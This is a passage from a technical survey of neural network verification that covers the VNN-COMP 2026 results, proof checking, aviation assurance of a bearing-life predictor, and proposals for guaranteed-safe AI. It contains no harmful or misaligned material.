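Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 13 tools took part, and the regular track had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The people who proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which ranged from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest image classifier. The organizers ran every tool on rented machines that cost the same. Ten teams chose a machine with a graphics processor, and three instead chose one with a larger number of ordinary processors.

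A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it can't decide. The organizers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100, which makes 2,400 the highest possible total.

One wrong answer cancels 15 right ones, so a guess raises a tool's score on average if its chance of being right is above 15/16, or about 94%. A negative total on a benchmark counts as 0, so once a tool is below zero there, more mistakes don't lower its score. These rules may work well for ranking research tools, but a safety case needs a verifier that is right far more often than 94% of the time.

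### Linear bounds on a graphics processor

The winner, as in 2025, was α,β-CROWN, the verifier used in several of the earlier cases. It combines branch and bound with linear bounds that a graphics processor can compute quickly. The small network from the first section shows how the bounds work:

f(x) = 4·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 8·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between 0 and 1.

There, a linear program gave an upper bound of 1.5. α,β-CROWN can get the same bound without a linear programming solver, by replacing each ReLU with a straight line. The first ReLU's output is at most 0.75x, as before. The second enters with a minus sign, so it needs a line that never rises above its graph. Any line α(x − 0.5) with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. Therefore

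f(x) ≤ 3x − 8α(x − 0.5).

The highest value of the right-hand side is 3 for α = 0, 4 for α = 1, and 1.5 for α = 3/8. All three are valid upper bounds, so the tool can adjust α by gradient steps to find the lowest bound.

The β in the name handles splits. In the part of the problem where a neuron is on, its input z is at least 0, so adding β·z to the upper bound, with β at least 0, keeps the bound valid. The tool can then maximize over the original, simple range of inputs and still benefit from the split. These calculations are mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many parts at once.

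SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs a gradient search for counterexamples and then computes the same kind of linear bounds, but it never branches. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, which suggests how much branching adds. Part of the difference may come from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

Vibecheck, a new verifier written largely by AI, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also co-wrote the study of aircraft collisions, built it in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck combines several known methods with its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors.

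### Results on the regular track

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
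| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The "proofs" column counts every answer of "holds" that received credit, and some of those answers are not really proofs, as explained below.

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 instances, or 94%. Its developers proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and teams could choose settings for their own tools, so its success rate on an unfamiliar network may be lower. It received no credit for the remaining 209 instances:

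| Networks | Instances | No credit |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 200 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 photo classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 40 |
| Fully connected image classifiers, 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet photo classifier, 3.6 million | 200 | 23 |
| Image classifiers trained to be easy to certify | 60 | 22 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with two-valued weights, 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 9 |
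| Simplified object detector | 72 | 6 |
| Four other benchmarks | 250 | 4 |

### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its specifications, taking less than 30 seconds for each of the first 15 and about 18 minutes for each of the other three. Some of these specifications allow only one pixel to change. In those, most neurons probably can't switch between on and off, which leaves few cases to check separately. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved all 32 of its instances.

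α,β-CROWN could prove only 123 of the 200 specifications for the vision transformers, although these networks are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16. They have only two or three layers, and each pixel may change by at most 1/255. Transformers use an operation called attention, which multiplies quantities that both depend on the image, and straight lines bound such products less tightly than they bound a ReLU. The benchmark somewhat exaggerates the difficulty because it excludes images that a basic method could already verify. But language models also use attention, at a vastly larger scale.

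The classifiers trained for certification show why undecided instances matter. Before the competition, the benchmark's author ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 image specifications for six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. Of these runs, 5% timed out. The table shows the results for two CIFAR-10 networks with changes of up to 2/255, as percentages of test images.

| Network | Correct on unaltered images | Certified | Timed out |
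|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| Wider | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |

The standard network has more certificates but isn't necessarily more robust. If every timed-out specification were true, the wider network would be robust on 74.61% of images and the standard one on 72.62%. An engineer who chose between them by certified accuracy might be choosing the one that is easier to verify.

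No tool proved any of the 45 traffic sign classifier instances. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them, and the other nine remain undecided.

### Which counterexamples count

Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it by supplying an input, and the organizers run the network on that input.

Rounding makes it harder to judge whether a tool's answer is correct. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated an instance's constraints by less than a fixed tolerance. Suppose a network outputs its input x unchanged, x ranges from 0 to 1, and the output must stay below 1.00005. One tool correctly proves that this property holds. Another submits x = 1.00008 as a counterexample, which lies outside the input set but within a tolerance of 0.0001. If the judges accept it, both "holds" and "violated"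 count as correct.

In 2025 the organizers also noticed that an input could break a specification on one machine and not on another, so they published two sets of results, one with zero tolerance and one with a small tolerance (Wu, 2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*). According to Kaulen and colleagues, under zero tolerance the tool NNV received credit for answering "holds" on 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples on 29. These total 219, so the two tools must have received credit for contradictory answers on at least 19 instances. With a tolerance of one millionth, exactly 19 of NNV's answers became errors, and it fell from first place on that benchmark, with 1,900 points, to last, with −1,140.

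The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on the input. The organizers run the network on each submitted input with one fixed version of the software, and there are three possible outcomes:

- **The output breaks the specification exactly.** The counterexample earns full points, and any tool that answered "holds" gets a penalty.
- **The output misses by at most 0.0001.** The counterexample earns full points but can't be used to penalize a tool that answered "holds".
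- **The input lies outside the input set, or the output misses by more.** The tool that submitted it gets a penalty.

Two contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points in the second case. But a tool can no longer earn points with a counterexample outside the input set, and a borderline result can't count as a refutation. The organizers call the rule a compromise.

### What the penalties mean

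The organizers also count missing counterexamples as incorrect results, so a tool can receive a penalty for declaring a false specification true, reporting a violation that doesn't exist, or correctly reporting a violation but supplying a bad input as evidence.

Agate's 955 penalties appear to be mostly of the last kind. Its developer, David Shriver, describes it as unfinished and reports that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out. This fits the results, since Agate received credit for 254 proofs and no counterexamples. But it must have made at least one other kind of mistake, because it was also penalized on a benchmark where α,β-CROWN proved all 194 specifications.

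NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on the text classifiers, and nnenum received 54 of its 58 there. The competition report gives no cause for either. NeuralSAT had no penalties on these classifiers in 2025, and its team listed the same version of the program in 2026, so the stricter rule on inputs may be responsible, if NeuralSAT's counterexamples lay slightly outside the input set. nnenum's program, however, had changed since 2025.

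α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on an instance whose true answer remains unknown. If another tool had refuted a proof there, the organizers would have listed the specification as violated. The penalty was therefore probably for a rejected counterexample, and not for a false proof.

### False proofs that nobody catches

The scoring can identify a false "holds" result only if some tool finds a counterexample. If the counterexample is as rare as the narrow bump in the first section, a false proof may earn 10 points.

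On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT received credit for all 200 instances, apparently at about a second each, while no other tool could prove more than 123. ACT may have a better method, but the score alone can't show this, because the benchmark's creators had removed every image for which a strong gradient attack found a counterexample. A program that always printed "holds" would have had the same score, and the creators warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. There is some reason to doubt ACT's result, because on a benchmark of slanted digits it was penalized on seven of the eight instances for which other tools found counterexamples.

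SobolBox answers "holds" without attempting a proof. It samples the network, uses local search to push the most extreme outputs further, and gives this answer if none breaks the specification. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 the competition credited 204 of them and penalized only two of SobolBox's answers of any kind.

Two benchmarks are designed to expose such errors. One of them, SAT ReLU, encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, much as the hardness proof in the first section does. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the benchmark's author knows which. The organizers have not yet used these known answers for scoring, but they plan to consider it.

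The other, SoundnessBench, has 60 instances, some with counterexamples deliberately hidden from gradient search. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45 instances and Vibecheck in 39, but no other tool found them in more than 14. Without these two tools, many false proofs could have gone unnoticed. In 2025, CORA answered "holds" on 18 of the benchmark's 50 instances and NeuralSAT on 12, although α,β-CROWN received credit for a counterexample to every one. Those answers counted as errors only with the tolerance of one millionth.

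The best tool, α,β-CROWN, didn't declare the specification true in any of the 1,161 instances for which Vibecheck found counterexamples. If these instances are a fair sample, the 3/n rule puts α,β-CROWN's rate of false proofs below about 0.3% for violations that another tool can find. SoundnessBench has only 39 instances with hidden counterexamples, so the limit for those is about 8%. The true rates could be zero. However, α,β-CROWN's developers proposed SoundnessBench, so their tool may do better on it than on other hidden counterexamples.

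Agreement between tools is reassuring, but the tools aren't fully independent. SuperSimple uses the library that α,β-CROWN is built on, and Vibecheck and Bright use some of the same bounding methods. A mistake in a shared method or library could affect several tools.

ACT's developers can catch some bugs without a counterexample by comparing the network's actual values on sample inputs with the ranges the verifier computed for each neuron. In the first section, an imaginary bug set the first ReLU's upper bound to 0.2. Running the network at x = 1 would give 0.75 at that neuron and reveal the mistake, even if the final specification were true. But this is still testing, so it can miss a range that is wrong only for rare inputs.

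### Proofs that another program can check

A better remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For the small network above, a proof that f never exceeds 1 needs only two cases:

1. The first ReLU is off, so its term is 0. Use slope 0 for the second ReLU. The upper bound is 0.
2. The first ReLU is on, so its term is 4(x − 0.25). Use slope 1/2 for the second ReLU. The upper bound is 4(x − 0.25) − 4(x − 0.5) = 1.

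The proof file contains the split and the two slopes. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each slope lies between 0 and 1, and that neither bound exceeds 1. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the slope of 1/2. If a bug had produced 1/4 instead, the second bound would be 2x, which reaches 2, so the checker would reject the proof.

Larger proofs also use upper and lower bounds on individual neurons, and each needs its own justification. The checker would reject the false bound of 0.2, because x can be 1, which makes x − 0.25 equal to 0.75.

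The size of such a proof depends mainly on the number of cases. A collision-avoidance network has 300 ReLUs, so each case needs up to 300 slopes, or about 2.4 kilobytes at 8 bytes per number. A proof with a million cases would take up to 2.4 gigabytes, plus the justifications for the neuron bounds. Checking a case uses each of the network's roughly 13,000 weights about once, so a million cases take about 13 billion multiplications. An ordinary computer can do that in seconds or minutes, though arithmetic with exact fractions would take much longer. Finding the proof takes more work than checking it, because the verifier tries many slopes and the checker uses only the final ones.

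Some proofs would be far larger. The harder quadrotor certificate by Shi and colleagues required 2.7 billion subproblems, so a proof with even 100 bytes for each would take up 270 gigabytes. A checker could avoid storing all of this by checking the proof of each subproblem as soon as the verifier produces it.

The competition doesn't yet require proofs, though the organizers named this as a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. They cite several studies on producing proofs, including one by NeuralSAT's developers. If proofs had been required, ACT would have had to supply evidence for its 200 answers about vision transformers.

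With a checked proof, nobody has to trust the verifier, but the other four conditions from the first section still apply. Someone also has to make sure the checker reads the right network file and the right specification. The checker could have bugs too, but it can be much shorter than a verifier, so it is more practical to prove correct. It should calculate in exact fractions or round its bounds outward, because otherwise the kind of rounding error that caused wrong results in MIPVerify could do the same in the checker.

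## A predictor of component life under aviation rules: where proofs enter a safety case

A regulator has to decide how much a proof counts as evidence, even after it has been checked. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace examined this question in a project called ForMuLA, short for "Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance". Learning assurance is EASA's term for the evidence that engineers must collect while they develop a machine-learned system. In the project, which they reported on in April 2023, they tried formal methods on a network that predicts when a bearing will wear out.

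### The bearing predictor and its properties

The network estimates a bearing's remaining useful life, which is how much longer the bearing can function. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the bearings are in airborne equipment and the estimate supports maintenance on the ground. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes the inputs as readings from several sensors at successive times, sometimes with information about the flight phase, mission and environment. A good estimate would let an airline service a part when needed instead of at fixed intervals, which could avoid some inspections and postpone others.

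Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turned the predictor into a public test problem for verifiers. It contains three convolutional ReLU networks with different numbers of filters and different input sizes. The properties are of three types:

- Stability: when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by up to a set percentage, from 5% to 40%, the estimate changes only slightly.
- Monotonicity: when the readings shift steadily in one direction, by 5% to 20%, the estimate moves in the expected direction. For example, signs of greater wear should not lengthen the predicted life.
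- If-then rules: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in a given range.

The network f is stable at a recorded input x₀ if |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ ε for every x in X, the set of inputs that the permitted changes to x₀ can produce.

Like the classifier that gives every image the same label, a network that always predicted 1,000 hours would satisfy the first two types of property. We could detect the flaw only by checking the if-then rules or comparing the predictions with real bearings.

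### What the verifiers decided

At the 2022 competition, the verifier nnenum proved 16 of the properties and refuted 45. α,β-CROWN proved 15 and found 46 counterexamples, but received a penalty for failing to save one of them. At least 16 properties are therefore true and at least 46 are false. The competition allowed at most six hours for all the properties, an average of less than six minutes each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* still includes the benchmark.

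The predictor's many counterexamples may reflect unreasonable specifications rather than faults in the network. A script generated the stability and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen test inputs, with changes of various sizes. A bearing whose vibration rises by 40% may really have less life left, and a network that ignored the change would be wrong. An engineer has to judge whether the specification was reasonable before treating a counterexample as a fault, as with the digits whose pixels could each change by 0.4.

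The proofs also cover less than the requirements do. Engineers want the estimate to be stable for every input in the operating domain. Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced this requirement with local properties around test data points. They checked these properties by combining abstract interpretation, which computes bounds much as interval arithmetic does, with simulations that look for counterexamples. They did not determine how much error the replacement introduces, leaving that for future work.

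The proofs could leave much of the input space uncovered. Suppose a property lets 16 inputs vary by 5% of their range in either direction. Around one test point, it covers a tenth of each input's range, and so only 10⁻¹⁶ of the possible combinations of the 16, even with all other inputs fixed. Proofs around a thousand test points would cover at most 10⁻¹³. Real readings are far from evenly spread, so the proofs may cover a much larger share of the inputs the network receives in service, but someone would have to show that with data.

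A proof can help extend a test result to the inputs around the test point, though. Suppose the estimate for a recorded bearing was wrong by 20 hours, and a verifier has proved that the estimate changes by at most 30 hours within X. If engineers can also show that the bearing's true remaining life varies by at most 10 hours across X, the error anywhere in X is at most 20 + 30 + 10 = 60 hours. The first number comes from testing, the second from the proof and the third from knowledge of how bearings wear.

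### Which assurance objectives a proof can meet

Airborne software normally follows the DO-178C standard. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) explains why two of the standard's usual checks reveal little about a network. One measures whether the tests have run every part of the code. A network's code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, so a few tests can run all of it, whatever the weights are. The other check traces each piece of code to a requirement, but no individual weight corresponds to a requirement. Neither check would reveal unintended behavior that training had introduced.

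Cofer, who works at Collins, looks for such behavior between the training examples (generalization), in response to small disturbances around them (stability), and near the boundary of the operating domain (robustness). ForMuLA concluded that formal methods can help meet EASA's objectives for stability, robustness and intended behavior. The conclusion comes from a regulator and a manufacturer that wants approval for such systems, and Cofer's listed goals include positioning Collins as a technical leader. But the benchmark is public, so other researchers can check what verifiers can prove about these networks.

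The project assessed data quality with statistical methods, because a verifier checks the network and not the recordings it learned from. If the recordings included only bearings that wore out gradually, every property could still hold for a network that had never learned to recognize a sudden crack. EASA also found that the verification tools must scale better before they can handle models with many inputs.

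Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) examined the data problem more closely in *MLEAP*, a larger project for EASA. They identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of these factors, and all required careful interpretation by experts. They also warn that some proposed measures of how well a network will generalize are negatively correlated with how well it does.

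### The other claims in a safety case

Bloomfield and Khlaaf (2020) recommend structuring the assurance of autonomous vehicles as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "maintenance based on this predictor does not make a bearing failure in flight more likely". The argument breaks it down into smaller claims and explains why they imply it, and each of these needs its own evidence. For the bearing predictor, the smaller claims could include these:

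| Claim | Main evidence | Can a verifier prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The data represent bearings in service | Statistical checks and expert review | No |
| Inputs in service stay in the operating domain | Sensor limits and run-time checks | No |
| The specification describes what safe maintenance needs | Analysis of how bearings wear and fail | No |
| The network meets the specification over the stated input sets | Formal proof | Yes |
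| The verifier made no error | Tool qualification or a separate proof checker | No |
| The installed program behaves like the verified network | Tests on the target hardware and rounding bounds | Partly |

A failure in any row can undermine the main claim. Guidance from the University of York allows either tests or formal methods for verifying a learned model, so a developer could also support the fourth row with tests. Those tests would have the limits described in the first section.

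The last row needs attention because the network changes between training and installation. Under the draft aviation standard that Cofer outlines, developers first verify the trained model, then implement it by conventional methods and show that the implementation preserves the verified properties. A proof in real arithmetic is not enough to show this.

### Why the verifier itself may need approval

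An engineer who relies on a verifier's answer has replaced part of the testing or review with a computer program. Aviation software rules require a tool to be qualified if it replaces, reduces or automates a required check, unless someone verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means showing with evidence that it is dependable enough for this use, and the process has its own standard, DO-330.

On the bearing benchmark in 2022, the tool CGDTest reported that the 20th property held. α,β-CROWN reported a violation, and its developers supplied a valid counterexample after the scoring. If CGDTest had been the only tool used, its wrong answer would have looked like a proof.

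The requirements for qualifying a tool depend on the harm it could do if faulty. A program that generates flight code can insert an error, while a verifier can only miss one, so the requirements for a verifier are usually lighter. They become stricter for the most critical software if developers also use the verifier's results to justify skipping other checks, as they might want to do with a proof.

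NASA's *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* studied how to qualify formal methods tools under DO-330. The project examined theoretical problems that could make such tools unsound, simulated the qualification of two actual tool sets, and looked at ways to reduce risk when several tools work in a chain. A network verifier is often part of such a chain, in which one program converts the trained network to a standard format, another writes the specification, and an optimizer may do some of the calculations.

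With proofs that a separate program can check, the developer could qualify the short checker and leave the verifier unqualified.

### The rules late in 2026

Aviation assigns software a design assurance level according to the worst effect of a failure, from A (catastrophic) through D (minor) to E (no safety effect). DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, has covered formal methods for conventional software since 2011. For neural networks, the documents below allow proofs but don't require them at any level.

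EASA's main guidance is the second issue of its AI concept paper, from March 2024. It applies to "level 1" and "level 2" systems. These levels describe how people and machines share the work, not how dangerous a failure would be. Level 2 includes systems that make decisions automatically under human oversight. According to Cofer, the ForMuLA project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for certain objectives, meaning a way of meeting them that EASA expects to accept. The project did not recommend specific methods or tools.

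EASA has a rulemaking task on AI, RMT.0742, that draws on the MLEAP findings. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA describes the objectives, but no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet them.

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, has been drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation, which Cofer calls AS6983. Under the 2023 outline, developers must show that the trained model generalizes and is stable and robust. Cofer expects that the evidence could come from formal methods, other mathematical reasoning, or extremely dense training and test data, so a proof would be one option among several.

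What this would mean at each level depends on the network. Cofer suggests starting with two groups:

- Level D systems of any complexity, for which tests could suffice along with a description of the operating domain, the data sets and the basic design.
- Networks with a small number of well-defined sensor inputs, which could qualify for levels up to A if developers justify the absence of unintended behavior, with a proof or one of the alternatives.

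Cofer did not expect complex networks, such as those that process images, to meet the objectives for the higher levels yet. These proposals come from an engineer and are not rules.

In a July 2026 report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues apply a different approach, called Overarching Properties, to a level A system that uses machine learning to align an aircraft with the runway. Developers must show that they have defined the right behavior, that the system implements it, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The approach doesn't prescribe the development steps. A formal proof could support the second point, and perhaps the third. The FAA's sponsorship doesn't commit it to accepting the approach. NASA (2024) also includes formal methods in a collection of evidence for assuring learned components, but leaves open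 how much evidence is enough at each level.

The bearing predictor itself has to meet less strict requirements. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) explains that an operator's authority validates health-monitoring algorithms that run on the ground, and that these algorithms can replace or adjust only maintenance tasks unrelated to safety. It adds that standards for assuring them are "still being written". ForMuLA therefore tested formal methods on a use where a mistake would mostly cost money. That was a sensible place to start, but we learn little from it about how much proof a regulator would demand for a level A system.

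### The case for relying more on proofs

Proofs are most valuable at the highest levels, where testing would take impractically long, and they can find faults that tests miss. Cofer reports an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The analysis confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters away. It also found that the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance considered, an unintended fault of the kind an engineer can correct before the first flight.

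Proofs may also become useful for assessing generalization, which developers usually do statistically. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a method from Collins that bounds the error on unseen inputs with certainty instead of at a confidence level. Any such bound requires some knowledge of the right answers between the data points, like the 10 hours in the bearing example. That knowledge is easier to get when the network replaces a lookup table or a known formula than when it predicts how a metal part will fail.

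Choosing a model that is easier to verify can also extend what can be proved. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* describes a predictor built from piecewise polynomials, whose design makes the estimate monotonic under stated conditions. A solver could handle it without approximation, but nobody has run one on it yet. A simpler model can still miss damage that its data don't show, and the paper acknowledges that a rule tying the estimate to the model's own measure of damage doesn't help if the model misses the damage.

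### The case for a conventional backup

The other approach is to limit what the network can do. Collins demonstrated this with a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. Separate software predicts where the intruder will go and where each route would take the aircraft, then assesses the predicted encounter and chooses which route to follow. The demonstration included a moving storm cell and a network the engineers had deliberately made defective.

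If this works, the safety case needs no proof about the network, only evidence that the monitor recognizes danger while the backup can still prevent it, that the backup does prevent it, and that the switch to the backup works. The monitor, backup and switch can be conventional software, for which regulators already have standards. The backup also protects against faults that a proof about the network would not cover, such as rounding errors or a damaged network file.

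VerSAILLE proves in advance that the network always obeys the safe control rule. The car that follows another at a constant speed could instead use a simple monitor, which would check each of the network's choices against the rule as the car drives and override any that breaks it. This would take only a few multiplications at each step.

But the monitor relies on a model of the plant, just as a proof about the closed loop does. If the intruder turns unexpectedly, or the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the monitor may switch to the backup too late. In the collision that Bak and Tran attributed to the system's short range, a backup with the same range and the same choice of turns might have done no better. A more cautious monitor switches earlier, but it also overrides the network more often when nothing is wrong, and the aircraft then loses whatever advantage the network offered.

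A backup also has to exist. Collision avoidance has one, and Cofer notes that networks for such simple tasks mainly save memory or computing time. For tasks that depend on vision, there may be no conventional program that can do the job, in which case the backup can only be a safe way to break off the task, such as abandoning a landing.

For the bearing predictor, the obvious backup is the existing maintenance schedule. Suppose an airline replaces a bearing every 2,000 flight hours. It could let the network bring a replacement forward but never postpone one. If the network predicted too long a life, the airline would still replace the bearing at 2,000 hours. If it predicted too short a life, the airline would replace a bearing that was still usable. Neither mistake would make a failure in flight more likely than it is today.

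This arrangement does not allow longer intervals between services, which was one of the benefits Collins hoped for. Letting the network keep a bearing in service for 2,600 hours would require evidence about the network itself, including proofs that its estimates behave properly for bearings of that age. It would also require data on such bearings, and the airline has hardly any because it replaces them all at 2,000 hours.

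## General-purpose AI: proposals for guaranteed safety and the objections

The bearing predictor outputs one number, so engineers can describe which errors would be dangerous. That is harder for a general-purpose AI system, which can write software, give medical advice or control a robot, because much of the harm it could do depends on what happens after the output leaves the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending formal guarantees to such systems. Its 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote the Reluplex paper.

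### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. It plays the role that the plant's equations play for a controller.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

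Suppose an AI system will run a power grid. The world model would contain the grid's equations and the possible patterns of demand and equipment failure. The specification might require that the chance of a blackout in any year stay below one in 10,000. The verifier would then have to prove that the AI's proposed controller meets this bound.

The proof could cover a small controller instead of the general-purpose AI itself. The AI could design the controller and write the proof, and a "gatekeeper" program would let the controller run only after checking the proof. The AI could remain unverified, provided that it had no other way to affect the world.

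Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by strength. World models range from level 0, where assumptions about the world are only implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proved to follow from the laws of physics is at level 4. On this scale, the image generators in the braking study are at level 1, while a plant model that engineers have written and checked by hand comes close to level 3.

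Specifications range from none at all (level 0) to a complete account of what people want in every context (level 7). Verifiers range from no quantitative guarantee (level 0), through increasingly rigorous testing and sampling, to formal proof (level 10). A system can therefore combine a level 10 proof with a level 1 world model, and the result is then only as trustworthy as that model.

### Harm is hard to specify

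In "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety" (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that guarantees of this kind can't be achieved for the threats that worry people most. One difficulty is that nobody can express harm in the world as a formula. We already saw this problem with a certified digit classifier, and "don't help anyone hurt people" is much harder to formalize than "read this digit correctly".

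*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organized by Rajeev Alur, supports the objection. The participants agreed that what counts as safe depends on the context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. The report adds that formal verification often can't handle semantic properties, which depend on what an input or output means, because they typically have no formula.

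Defenders reply that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people value. It can be stricter than necessary and cover one task at a time. Dalrymple later directed Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and Nora Ammann, another of the 17 researchers, now directs it. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing.

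This reply works well for the power grid, where engineers agree on what a blackout is. But the comparison with doing nothing can be too lenient. If the grid would certainly fail without a controller, no controller could raise the probability of a blackout, and every design would pass. The reply also works poorly for an AI that talks to the public. The harm from an answer about chemistry depends on who reads it and what they do next, so the specification needs a world model that includes people.

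### Models of the world leave things out

Dickson's second objection is that such world models don't exist. The threats of greatest concern, such as engineered diseases, involve living cells and human societies, which are far too complex to model accurately enough for a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that a world model can be incomplete as long as it explicitly represents uncertainty about what it leaves out. When a probability is unknown, the model can allow a range of values and the proof can cover the worst case in that range. Ammann calls this Knightian uncertainty and wants the programme's modeling language to handle it alongside ordinary probabilities. The one-dimensional plant was a small example of this approach, since a wider margin made its proof cover a range of coefficients.

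A wider range of possible worlds also rules out more actions. For a new drug or a message to a million people, a range wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty would probably include worlds in which almost any action ends badly, so the verifier would reject every useful plan.

Defenders also propose run-time monitoring, in which software compares incoming observations with the world model and switches to a safe fallback when they disagree. As with the backup planners in aviation, this helps only if the disagreement shows up before the harm is done. A grid operator can take back control from a faulty program, but switching to a fallback won't bring back an organism that has already escaped from a laboratory.

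### Proofs about physical systems start from measurements

Even with perfect equations, predicting a physical system requires measuring its starting state. Dickson argues that we can therefore expect guarantees only about rough approximations of physical behavior, and only over short periods. If an error doubles every two days, for example, an initial error of 0.1% grows to about 100% in 20 days.

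The reply here is stronger, because a controller can keep measuring. For the car in the crosswind, each new position reading replaced the old one, so sensor errors never accumulated. But this argument requires a proven limit on the sensor error and a system that can correct itself, so it offers little assurance when a single decision by an AI has consequences that unfold over years.

A regulator who receives a proof also needs measurements to establish that it describes the system in question and not some other one. Ammann lists as an open problem how to give an outside party good reason to believe this.

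### What researchers have proved about transformers

Most general-purpose AI systems use transformers, which even the competition's best verifier often couldn't handle at about 70,000 parameters.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to make proofs shorter by first working out how a network works internally. They trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention layer, to output the largest number in a short list. There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running a network on all of them proves its accuracy, but the proof is long.

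A shorter proof uses the mechanism by which these networks find the largest number. They give it most of their attention and then copy it to the output. One can check how much more attention a network gives to larger numbers than to smaller ones, assume the worst case for everything else, and conclude that the network must be right on at least a certain share of inputs. This requires checking far fewer than 17 million cases.

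Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies of this kind and compared them. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. They also found that, even after the main mechanism is explained, the weights still contain small errors with no apparent pattern. A proof has to assume that these errors all push in the worst direction at once, and together they make the bound weak.

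In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to small networks that learn group operations, a generalization of addition. Their proof took 30% as long as checking every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained.

In both studies, the proof covers the whole network and the specification is exactly right, since everybody agrees which of four numbers is largest. A chatbot has neither advantage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts, and no formula gives the right answer to each one.

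### A robot with a small verified part

Another approach is to leave the large model unverified and prove properties of a small network that makes the final decision. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's software into two parts. A large controller reads camera images and instructions in ordinary language, and summarizes them in a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module uses these numbers and readings from simple sensors to choose the robot's action.

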